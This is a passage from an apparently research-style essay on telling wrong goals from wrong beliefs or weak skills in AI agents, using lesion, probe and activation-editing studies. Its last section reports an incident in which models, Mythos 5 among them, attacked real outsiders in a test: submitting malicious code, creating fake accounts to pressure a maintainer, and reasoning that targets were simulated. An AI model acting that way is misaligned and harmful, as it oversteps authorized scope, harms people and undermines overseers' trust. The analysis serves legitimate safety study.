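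An agent that moves at random is equally likely to bump into either object, so a is 0.5, the formula divides by zero, and the goal score is undefined. The score becomes unreliable well before a reaches 0.5. With 1,000 test mazes, Lesion B's goal score has a standard error of about 0.05, even if the researcher knows a exactly. If a rose to 0.48, the standard error would be about 0.4. A lesion meant to reduce the agent's skill must therefore leave it enough skill to show where it is heading.

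The opposite problem arises when a lesion leaves the agent with no target. It wanders, and its competence score collapses even if it could still find a route to any square. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents in a three-dimensional world and penalized some of them for every step forward. At the highest penalty, they stopped moving forward. Prasad interprets similar behaviour in simpler grid worlds as unwillingness to make an effort, not inability to move, but a competence score would be the same for both. One of those grid worlds combined the movement penalty with a penalty for having threats in view. When the movement penalty was high, the agents stopped acting, so their tendency to avoid threats no longer showed.

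One remedy is to give the agent a target from outside. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of people with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex. These patients had trouble finding their way to new destinations and often went to familiar places instead. Frequent reminders of the destination improved their performance, but a warning that gave no information about it did not. They had evidently kept much of their ability to navigate but lost track of the goal. For an artificial agent, the equivalent of a reminder is an activation edit that marks a square as the target. If the wandering agent then walks there efficiently, it can still find routes.

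### Destroying a goal and replacing it

Lesion A seems to give the agent a new goal because it removes the attraction to cheese and leaves the attraction to the gem, which was already the agent's second choice. In an agent that had never learned to seek gems, the same damage would have left nothing to pursue, and the competence score would have fallen too. Whether a lesion appears to change only the goal therefore depends partly on what else the agent has learned to seek.

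Moskovitz and colleagues found a similar fallback in an artificial agent. They built it from two networks that received the same observations, one that training kept simple and another that could override it. A cue told the agent which of two places to go to, and one place came up more often in training. When the researchers removed the overriding network, the agent ignored the cue and always headed for the more frequent place. The simple network had learned to ignore the cue, even though both networks had the same size and connections and nobody had assigned the cue to either.

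This seems to be the closest anyone has come to a lesion that changes an agent's goal without impairing its skill. A double dissociation would also require a lesion that leaves the agent following the cue but makes it navigate badly. The designers built the agent in two parts, so the result doesn't show that a single network would divide in this way. The simple network may also have learned only the routes to the frequent place. If so, the lesion removed the ability to reach the other place along with the goal of going there.

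Replacing an agent's goal is stronger evidence of a separable objective than destroying it. If zeroing some activations leaves the agent aimless, it needs those activations to have a goal, but it might also need many other things, such as usable visual input. If setting the activations to different values sends the agent to different places with its usual skill, they determine which goal it has. A researcher could zero activations to find candidates, then try to write new targets into them.

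### A third score for perception

Lesion A may instead have stopped the agent from seeing the cheese. The agent would then go to the gem, as it always did in mazes without cheese. The goal and competence scores can't distinguish this from a loss of interest in cheese, so the experiment needs a third score.

The perception score has to come from a task where the agent uses the cheese as something other than a target. Suppose the agent also trains on a second game, marked by a blue border. Two doors stand beside the start, so that an agent that navigates poorly can still reach them. The left door leads to a reward if there is cheese anywhere in the maze, and the right door does if there is none. If p is the share of mazes in which the agent chooses correctly, the perception score is 2p − 1, so guessing scores 0 and always choosing correctly scores 1.

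With more invented numbers, the table becomes:

| Condition | Goal score | Competence score | Perception score | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 | |
| Lesion A, one possible result | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.94 | The agent sees the cheese but no longer seeks it |
| Lesion A, another possible result | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.05 | The agent cannot see the cheese |
| Lesion B | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.92 | The agent navigates badly |
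| Lesion C | No value | 0.08 | 0.93 | The agent has lost its target, its skill or both |
| Lesion C, with a target supplied by an edit | Set by the researcher | 0.85 | 0.93 | The agent had lost only its target |

The perception score works only if both games use the same cheese detector. If the network learned a separate detector for each game, a lesion could stop the agent from detecting the cheese in the maze without affecting its choice of door. The researcher would then mistake a failure of perception for a change of goal. A probe for the position of the cheese is a useful but weaker second check.

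Another simulation by Moskovitz and colleagues shows why this score matters. They trained the same kind of agent on the Stroop task, in which a colour word appears in coloured ink and a cue indicates whether to read the word or name the ink colour. The simple network learned to attend only to the word, ignoring both the cue and the ink colour. An agent left with this network alone would presumably read the word even when cued to name the ink colour. That would look like a change of goal, but the agent would also lack the information it needed to name the colour.

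### No full test on an agent so far

No published study appears to have run the full test on an agent. Mini and colleagues came close to completing the goal-score part with their edits to the maze agent, but they did not try to impair navigation while leaving the preference intact, and they did not test perception separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured both skill and pursuit of the proxy goal, but in undamaged policies.

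Prasad reports a "double dissociation" in agents. Agents penalized for moving forward stopped moving, and those that got a bonus on a "drug" tile spent up to 78 percent of their time there while moving as much as before. However, Prasad produced both effects by changing the reward during training, so they don't show which parts of a finished network do what. Half of the pattern is also uninformative because the normal agents never visited the drug tile, so a movement penalty couldn't have reduced their visits.

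*How Do You Act?* (2020) reports ablations of trained networks that control simulated carts and pendulums. Damaging the first layer hurt performance on tasks that involve swinging up a pole, and damaging the second hurt performance on tasks that involve controlling a cart. Ablations of up to a third hardly affected an agent that only had to swing up a pendulum, with no cart. These results suggest that the two skills depend on different layers, but neither skill is a goal. Some ablations improved performance, perhaps because they removed competing units. This matters because the usual argument from a double dissociation assumes that losing capacity never helps.

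Some parts of an agent should affect both the goal score and the competence score. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes planners with an evaluator that judges whether a target is within reach. Damaging the evaluator would probably change which targets the agent chooses and make it waste steps. That result would not rule out separate goal and competence circuits elsewhere in the network.

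### Lesions that separate abilities in language models

Researchers have run much larger lesion experiments on language models, to find out whether different abilities depend on different neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used 46 tasks in four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They estimated each neuron's importance to a task as

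(activation on the original question − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that neuron. They selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task and tested the model on a different task. During the test, they gave the selected neurons the activations they would have had on the alternative version of the question.

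Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, but by only 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The averages for each domain were:

| Domain the neurons came from | Loss on other tasks in that domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
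| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference was statistically significant in every domain except social reasoning. GPT-2, a small early model that fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, showed no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning. This is evidence that the division in the larger models doesn't come merely from differences in vocabulary between the tasks.

Selectivity depended on how many neurons the researchers altered. In one model, replacing the activations of the top 0.05 percent of neurons lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points outside it, a ratio of about 13. Replacing those of the top 5 percent lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of 2.6. The size of the drop also depended on the replacement values. For language tasks in the same model, within-domain accuracy fell by 19.6 points when the neurons got values from the alternative question,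 8.5 points when they were set to zero, and 6.2 points when they got average values. Values from the alternative question push the model towards a wrong answer, while the other two methods mostly remove information. An agent's goal score could likewise fall much further when a researcher writes in the gem's activations than when they erase the cheese's.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) got a less clear answer from five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared formal language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with functional ones, such as recalling a capital city. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 85 percent of the model's performance when everything outside it gets misleading activations. This tests whether the circuit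 is sufficient for the task, whereas damaging part of a model tests only whether that part is necessary and can miss other parts the task needs.

The circuits for any two tasks shared few connections. The typical overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal task and a functional one, where identical circuits score 1. This is poor evidence of a single network for formal language. But when Hanna and colleagues ran one task using another task's circuit, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. The typical scores were 0.11 for two formal tasks, 0.14 for two functional tasks, and 0.05 or less for one of each, where 1 is the full model's performance. The researchers trust this measure more because it accounts for how much each connection matters. So the evidence for a division depends partly on whether researchers measure how many connections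 two circuits share or how well one task's circuit performs the other task.

A division may also exist in some models but not others. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) compared rules based on sentence structure, as in natural languages, with artificial rules based on counting words, such as always putting "doesn't" in a fixed position. They ablated the 1 percent of neurons that mattered most for each kind of rule. For comparison, they also ablated random neurons in the same layers. In Llama 3.1, Mistral and the larger of two Qwen 2 models, ablating the neurons for one kind of rule mainly harmed judgements about that kind. In Llama 2 and the smaller Qwen 2 model, the damage was not selective.

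Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that larger models and more training data may lead to more specialization. Parameter count can't be the whole explanation, since the selective Qwen model has only 1.5 billion parameters and the Llama 2 model has 7 billion. They also checked whether the lesions merely separated familiar sentences from strange ones. When they replaced every word with a nonsense word, damage to the neurons for English sentence structure still mainly harmed judgements about sentence structure.

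### Choosing neurons by their effect

All these studies chose which parts to examine by estimating how much each part matters to a task. This is sensible because random lesions of a large model usually do little, but it affects what the results show. In Han and colleagues' formula, a neuron whose activation is 3 on both versions of a question has an importance of zero, however much the model relies on it. The selection therefore leaves out neurons that do the same work on both versions, such as recognizing that the input is a question. Replacing their activations with those from the other version would also change nothing. The small losses across domains show that the selected neurons are specialized, but the domains could still share many neurons that were not selected.

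Likewise, in the maze, a researcher who selected the neurons that differ most between heading for the cheese and heading for the gem would tend to leave out any route-finder that works the same way for both. If lesioning the selected neurons spared competence, that would still be good evidence that something sets the target separately from that route-finder. But it wouldn't show how much of the network is devoted to skill, or that the remaining parts have nothing to do with goals.

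Choosing lesions because they produce the desired pattern is a greater danger. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for damage that gives a model the broken speech of Broca's aphasia or the fluent speech of Wernicke's aphasia, which makes little sense. A classifier trained on patients' speech scored the model's retelling of Cinderella or its instructions for making a sandwich. The search disabled attention heads, the components that move information between words, until the classifier labeled the output as the chosen type. It then restored any heads that didn't need to be disabled. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 percent of the damaged models' answers.

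Those answers do not show that the search had found separate circuits for grammar and meaning. In a typical case, the lesions for the two types shared 54 percent of the heads in the smaller lesion. On new prompts, the damaged models were still impaired but showed the chosen type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. The search had found general damage that looked specific on the prompt used to select it. Activation edits worked better on new prompts, where adding the average difference between the activations for patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts produced the chosen type in 67 of 153 answers.

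Repairing the damage could also be misleading. For 83 percent of the heads in a typical lesion, restoring that head alone removed the aphasia-like speech. But 80 percent of the resulting answers were scrambled text, and only 13 percent resembled healthy speech. A researcher who repairs a lesion in an agent should therefore check that all three scores return to normal, not just that the chosen deficit is gone.

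### Why two abilities are not a goal and an ability

The language-model experiments show that researchers can separate abilities in a large network, but they only measure performance on tasks the researchers set. All of Han and colleagues' tasks require the model to give the correct answer, so damage that harms arithmetic and spares grammar separates two kinds of competence. To test for a separate goal, researchers would have to look for a lesion that makes the model pursue something else, such as flattering the user, while leaving it just as good at arithmetic and grammar.

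Separate abilities could make a goal look separate from competence when it isn't. Suppose the maze agent has no general route-finder. It has one complete routine for getting to cheese and another for getting to gems, each with its own way of finding a path. A lesion that destroys the cheese routine sends the agent to the gem, so the goal score falls and the competence score stays high. If the agent uses a separate detector to choose doors, its perception score stays high too. The result would match Lesion A, even though the lesion removed both the goal of getting cheese and the skill of finding a path to it.

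The researcher can test for this by measuring competence in mazes with only cheese and in mazes with only a gem. If the agent uses one route-finder for both objects, some lesion should make it worse at reaching both by a similar amount, without changing which one it prefers. If it has a separate routine for each object, damaging one routine should impair its routes to that object only. A lesion that impairs both could still have damaged something else they share, such as wall detection, so the researcher would also need to score how well the agent detects walls. The researcher could also test the agent by supplying a target in a place where neither object ever appeared in training.

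## Wrong belief or wrong goal in language-model and robot agents

Even without a lesion test, researchers can read part of what a large agent represents about its surroundings and compare that with the agent's behavior. If an agent takes a wrong turn in a maze, but the turn was right according to its internal map, the map is probably wrong. If the turn was wrong according to the map too, the agent may have planned badly or been heading somewhere else.

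### A language model and its map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model. At each step the model receives the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and writes some reasoning and then a move. The researchers prompt it to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. They generated 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, ranging from no obstacles to a full maze.

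The model always moved optimally in grids without obstacles, but only 66.6 percent of the time in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. So it had no fixed bias towards one part of the grid, unlike the maze agent that favours the top-right corner.

The researchers tried to recover the model's map by training probes on its activations from just before it began to reason. Each probe used these activations and a square's coordinates to classify the square as open, a wall, the goal, the agent's position or outside the grid. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70 percent of the time, and 75.7 percent on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe was right only 39.1 percent of the time on those grids, so the model does not store the map in a simple form.

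The decoded maps are blurred. The probe correctly labelled the goal square in 83 to 99 percent of cases, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too, and it missed many walls. When it was limited to one square for the goal or the agent, that square was on average less than two steps from the right one.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the map, compared with about 87 percent on the true grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9 percent were optimal on the map, ranging from 37.4 to 88.4 percent depending on the kind of grid. They conclude that an inaccurate map, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explains a substantial share of the failures.

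The conclusion is plausible, but the same data contain moves that count against it. The last two rows of this table follow from percentages that Arghal and colleagues report:

| Share of all moves (percent) | 7 by 7 grids | 15 by 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal on the true grid | 97.3 | 78.7 |
| Optimal on the decoded map | 90.1 | 78.5 |
| Optimal only on the decoded map | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| Optimal only on the true grid | 8.6 | 13.1 |

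If the model chose its moves using the decoded map, it should rarely make moves that are right on the true grid but wrong on the map. On the largest grids, such moves are as common as moves that are right only on the map. The model can reread the grid in its prompt while it reasons, so it probably has better information than the probe recovered.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing a single square for the goal discards the uncertainty in the model's map. When they counted a move as right if it suited any of several likely goal positions, the maps fitted the moves better than the true grid did. Some of that improvement is automatic, because allowing more positions makes more moves count as right. A comparison with maps that put the goal in a random nearby square would show how much of the improvement is automatic.

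They also tested whether these activations control the model's moves. They took pairs of small grids that differed in the agent's or goal's position and required different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, but doing this for the grid's symbols is close to showing the model a different grid. The probes therefore show what information is present, but we don't know how much of the decoded map the model uses.

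After the model had written its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 percent, but the model's next move became easier to predict. A decoder that predicted up to ten moves at once got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions, although the decoder got all of the first five right only 7.3 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from the layout of the grid towards the choice of the next move. The maze-solving network shows a similar shift from places to moves across its layers.

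### A key that opens nothing

In grids where a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In other grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3 percent of those runs.

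The 75 percent is modest evidence of an attraction to the key, because about half of all random moves in an open space would bring the model closer to it. Non-optimal moves were also rare, at about 3 percent of all moves. The model's preference for the route with the key is better evidence, because that route took no extra steps and an indifferent agent should take each route about equally often.

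This failure is hard to classify. The model reached the goal in 98.9 percent of the runs without a door, so if reaching the goal is all that counts, it hardly failed. If the intended goal is to get there in the fewest steps, a detour to the key looks like competent pursuit of something else, which would make it a goal failure. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt does not always suppress this association.

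A false belief would explain the detours equally well. The prompt for these grids states that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door, and the model might wrongly conclude that it will need the key. Researchers could add to the prompt that there are no doors and the key does nothing. If the detours stopped, a false belief would be the better explanation. If they continued, it would be more natural to say that the model is drawn to keys. Calling the key a pebble while keeping the same rules would test whether the attraction depends on what the model learned about keys in training.

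### Skill that goes unused

A model can also have the right goal and the necessary skill but not fully use the skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tests for this with simulated building blocks. In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. For a block 8 centimetres tall, a single measurement is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 measurements by 0.2.

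The researchers first recorded how accurately each model estimated the height of one block when this was its only task. They used these errors to simulate the towers the model would build if it measured blocks as accurately in the larger task. Suppose towers of two random blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 17 and the model's real towers average 16. The model's goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

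Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, did not make full use of their skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models that scored poorly often took too few measurements, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat. Current models are much more capable and may behave differently. Still, the pattern is hard to classify as either goal failure or capability failure, because a model that measures carelessly still has the skill, and nothing suggests that it is pursuing another goal.

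The score also can't show why a model is careless. A model might stop after one measurement because it wrongly believes one is enough, or because it gives little weight to getting the answer right. Researchers could tell these causes apart by asking the model, before it builds the tower, how accurate its estimate is.

### What a robot represents and what it decides

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, try to draw such distinctions by looking inside the network. They study policies that take in camera images and a written instruction, such as to put a black bowl on a plate, and output robot arm movements. When the gripper closes short of the bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy got the bowl's position wrong or triggered the grip too early.

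The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the policy's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features track the state of the scene, such as "gripper near the bowl", and others track decisions, such as "gripper closing next". If the closing feature is active while the near-the-bowl feature is not, the method classifies the failure as an early decision to close rather than a poor estimate of the bowl's position.

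The researchers named a feature only if the named fact was true almost every time the feature was active, and the name also had to hold in new episodes. For features named as decisions, they also forced the feature to stay active while the robot ran. In one policy, forcing a single feature raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from 0–25 percent to 92–100 percent for 12 of 14 kinds of motion. An alarm based on the named features distinguished failing episodes from successful ones with a score of 0.991, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An alarm that used the full activations scored 0.988 and raised twice as many false alarms.

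The evidence for the decision features is strong, but the diagnosis also depends on the state features, which the researchers did not test in the same way. A state feature might record that the gripper is near the bowl without affecting what the policy does. It is also hard to interpret a state feature that is inactive. Under the naming rule, the named fact must be true when the feature is active, but the feature can be inactive on many of the occasions when the fact is true. The policy could therefore represent the gripper as near the bowl through some other feature while the named one is inactive.

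A robot that closes its gripper too early is still trying to pick up the right bowl, so this isn't a wrong goal either. The method separates what a policy represents from what it is about to do. To find a wrong goal, researchers would need to identify a feature for the object the robot is trying to reach and show that changing this feature makes the arm reach for another object as skillfully as before.

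Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models show a similar separation, encoding the harmfulness of a request separately from their tendency to refuse it. The finding concerns representation and doesn't identify anything in the models as a goal. But it makes it easier to imagine a failure in which a model represents an action as harmful and carries it out anyway.

### Why a web agent was harder to explain

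Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, looked for the cause of a simple error that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, made while using live websites. At each step the model had to choose from a list of possible actions, but in 32.6 percent of 2,071 actions it invented one that was not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not among the options, although it could have clicked a link marked "Shop".

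The model seems to have the right goal here, since searching is a sensible way to find a car. It might falsely represent the page as having a search box, or it might have settled on searching without checking the list. Aghzal and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, because most of the invented actions fit a strategy the website doesn't support.

A linear probe could predict these errors before the model wrote anything, with a score of 0.80 on the same scale as the robot alarm. Using a probe's direction to edit the activations corrected 85 percent of the invented actions but turned 7 percent of the valid ones into invented ones. In 1,000 typical actions, that would correct about 277 and spoil about 47. An action counted as corrected if it was on the list, so it may not have been a good choice.

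The edit seems to repair the failure without showing what the model got wrong. It lost much of its effect when the researchers listed the actions in a slightly different format, so the direction is tied to how the prompt presents the actions and is unlikely to be a general signal for "this element exists" or "search anyway".

They couldn't trace the error to particular parts of the network either. Their best adjustment to selected components corrected 8.9 percent of the invented actions. The information the model relied on also varied from case to case. In about half of the valid steps, it had used the same page element earlier, so it could recover the name from its own history even after the researchers corrupted the list.

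Clean comparisons were equally hard to construct. In a maze, a researcher can move the cheese without changing anything else. When Aghzal and colleagues removed the model's chosen action from the list, the model invented an action in only 38 percent of cases, and the two runs then led to different pages with different histories. Any search for separate goal and belief variables in such an agent would face the same difficulties, so the failure to localize this error is only weak evidence that no such variables exist.

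### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues' split of errors into systematic ones (bias) and inconsistent ones (variance) avoids goals and beliefs altogether. For a mistake that an agent either makes or doesn't, the calculation is simple. Count a mistake as 1 and its absence as 0, and let p be the probability of a mistake. The average squared error is then

p = p² + p(1 − p)

where p² is the part due to bias and p(1 − p) the part due to variance. The share due to variance is 1 − p, so rare mistakes count as mostly inconsistent and frequent ones as mostly systematic.

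If we treat the runs with a useless key as repeated attempts at one task, p is 0.17 and variance accounts for 83 percent of the error. Yet the model's detours tend to lead towards the key. A steady but weak attraction can produce errors that look inconsistent. A false belief can produce consistent or inconsistent errors, depending on whether the agent forms it on every attempt.

Wrong beliefs and wrong goals can therefore each fall on either side of this division. An engineer can measure which side a mistake falls on without looking inside the network, and this determines whether repeated attempts help. If an agent makes a mistake in 17 percent of independent attempts, taking a majority vote of three attempts reduces the rate to about 8 percent. If it makes the mistake 90 percent of the time, the vote raises the rate to about 97 percent. Voting does not help when a single attempt does irreversible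 damage.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, encountered a failure of this more serious kind in a cybersecurity exercise that asked models to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in 9 of 43 runs. The test gave the model internet access and left out the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

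During the run, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. It may therefore have had an acceptable goal and a false belief. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this innocent explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and made as many as 16 other edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it could harm nobody, or asked it about the situation.

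The edits changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. After about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still went on to prepare or attempt an attack in all 25 samples. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25, which is still an alarming rate. By the calculation above, the model's error went from entirely systematic to 88 percent variance.

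These results count against the simple innocent explanation that the model attacked only because nothing told it the maintainer was real. If that were true, the edits should have stopped it. The direct prohibition worked much better than the facts did, even though one of the 16 edits already put the maintainer outside the authorized targets. This is what we would expect of a model that pursues its task by any route nobody has plainly forbidden and gives little weight to the harm it causes. But the edited summary still listed the attack among the planned next steps, so the model may partly have been continuing a plan it had already made.

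But the results don't show that the model believed during the attack that it was harming a real person. A model may use different computations to answer a direct question than to carry out a long task. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour.

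Mythos 5 also became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated as its attack went on, even with all 16 edits in its summary. The evidence did not justify this. Another model judged that the results of Mythos 5's actions counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and supported a link in one. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

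The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive is probably to complete the assigned task. A general lack of ability doesn't explain it, since Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from Anthropic. If they are right, the model's belief depends partly on what it is pursuing. In the corridor example, the agent's belief about the coin and the value it places on the coin were two numbers that could vary independently. In Mythos 5, a strong enough drive to finish the task may bias the belief towards whatever would make the next step acceptable. If an engineer corrected the belief, the model might soon form it again.

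Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios where they could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 5 in 1 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. When Opus 5 didn't attack, its reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Greater skill could overcome those obstacles, so a lack of capability may be hiding a goal failure in GPT-5.5.

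Low rates are also hard to interpret because some models may have behaved better after recognizing the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of samples, but newer Anthropic models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of the simulated runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

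All of this evidence consists of what the models wrote and did. To learn which belief guides an attack, researchers could train a probe on unrelated tasks to detect whether a model represents the people it deals with as real, then apply it during an attack. If the probe kept indicating real people, the fault would lie in how the model uses that information. If it switched to indicating simulated people, they could use an activation edit to hold the representation at "real" and see whether the attack stopped.
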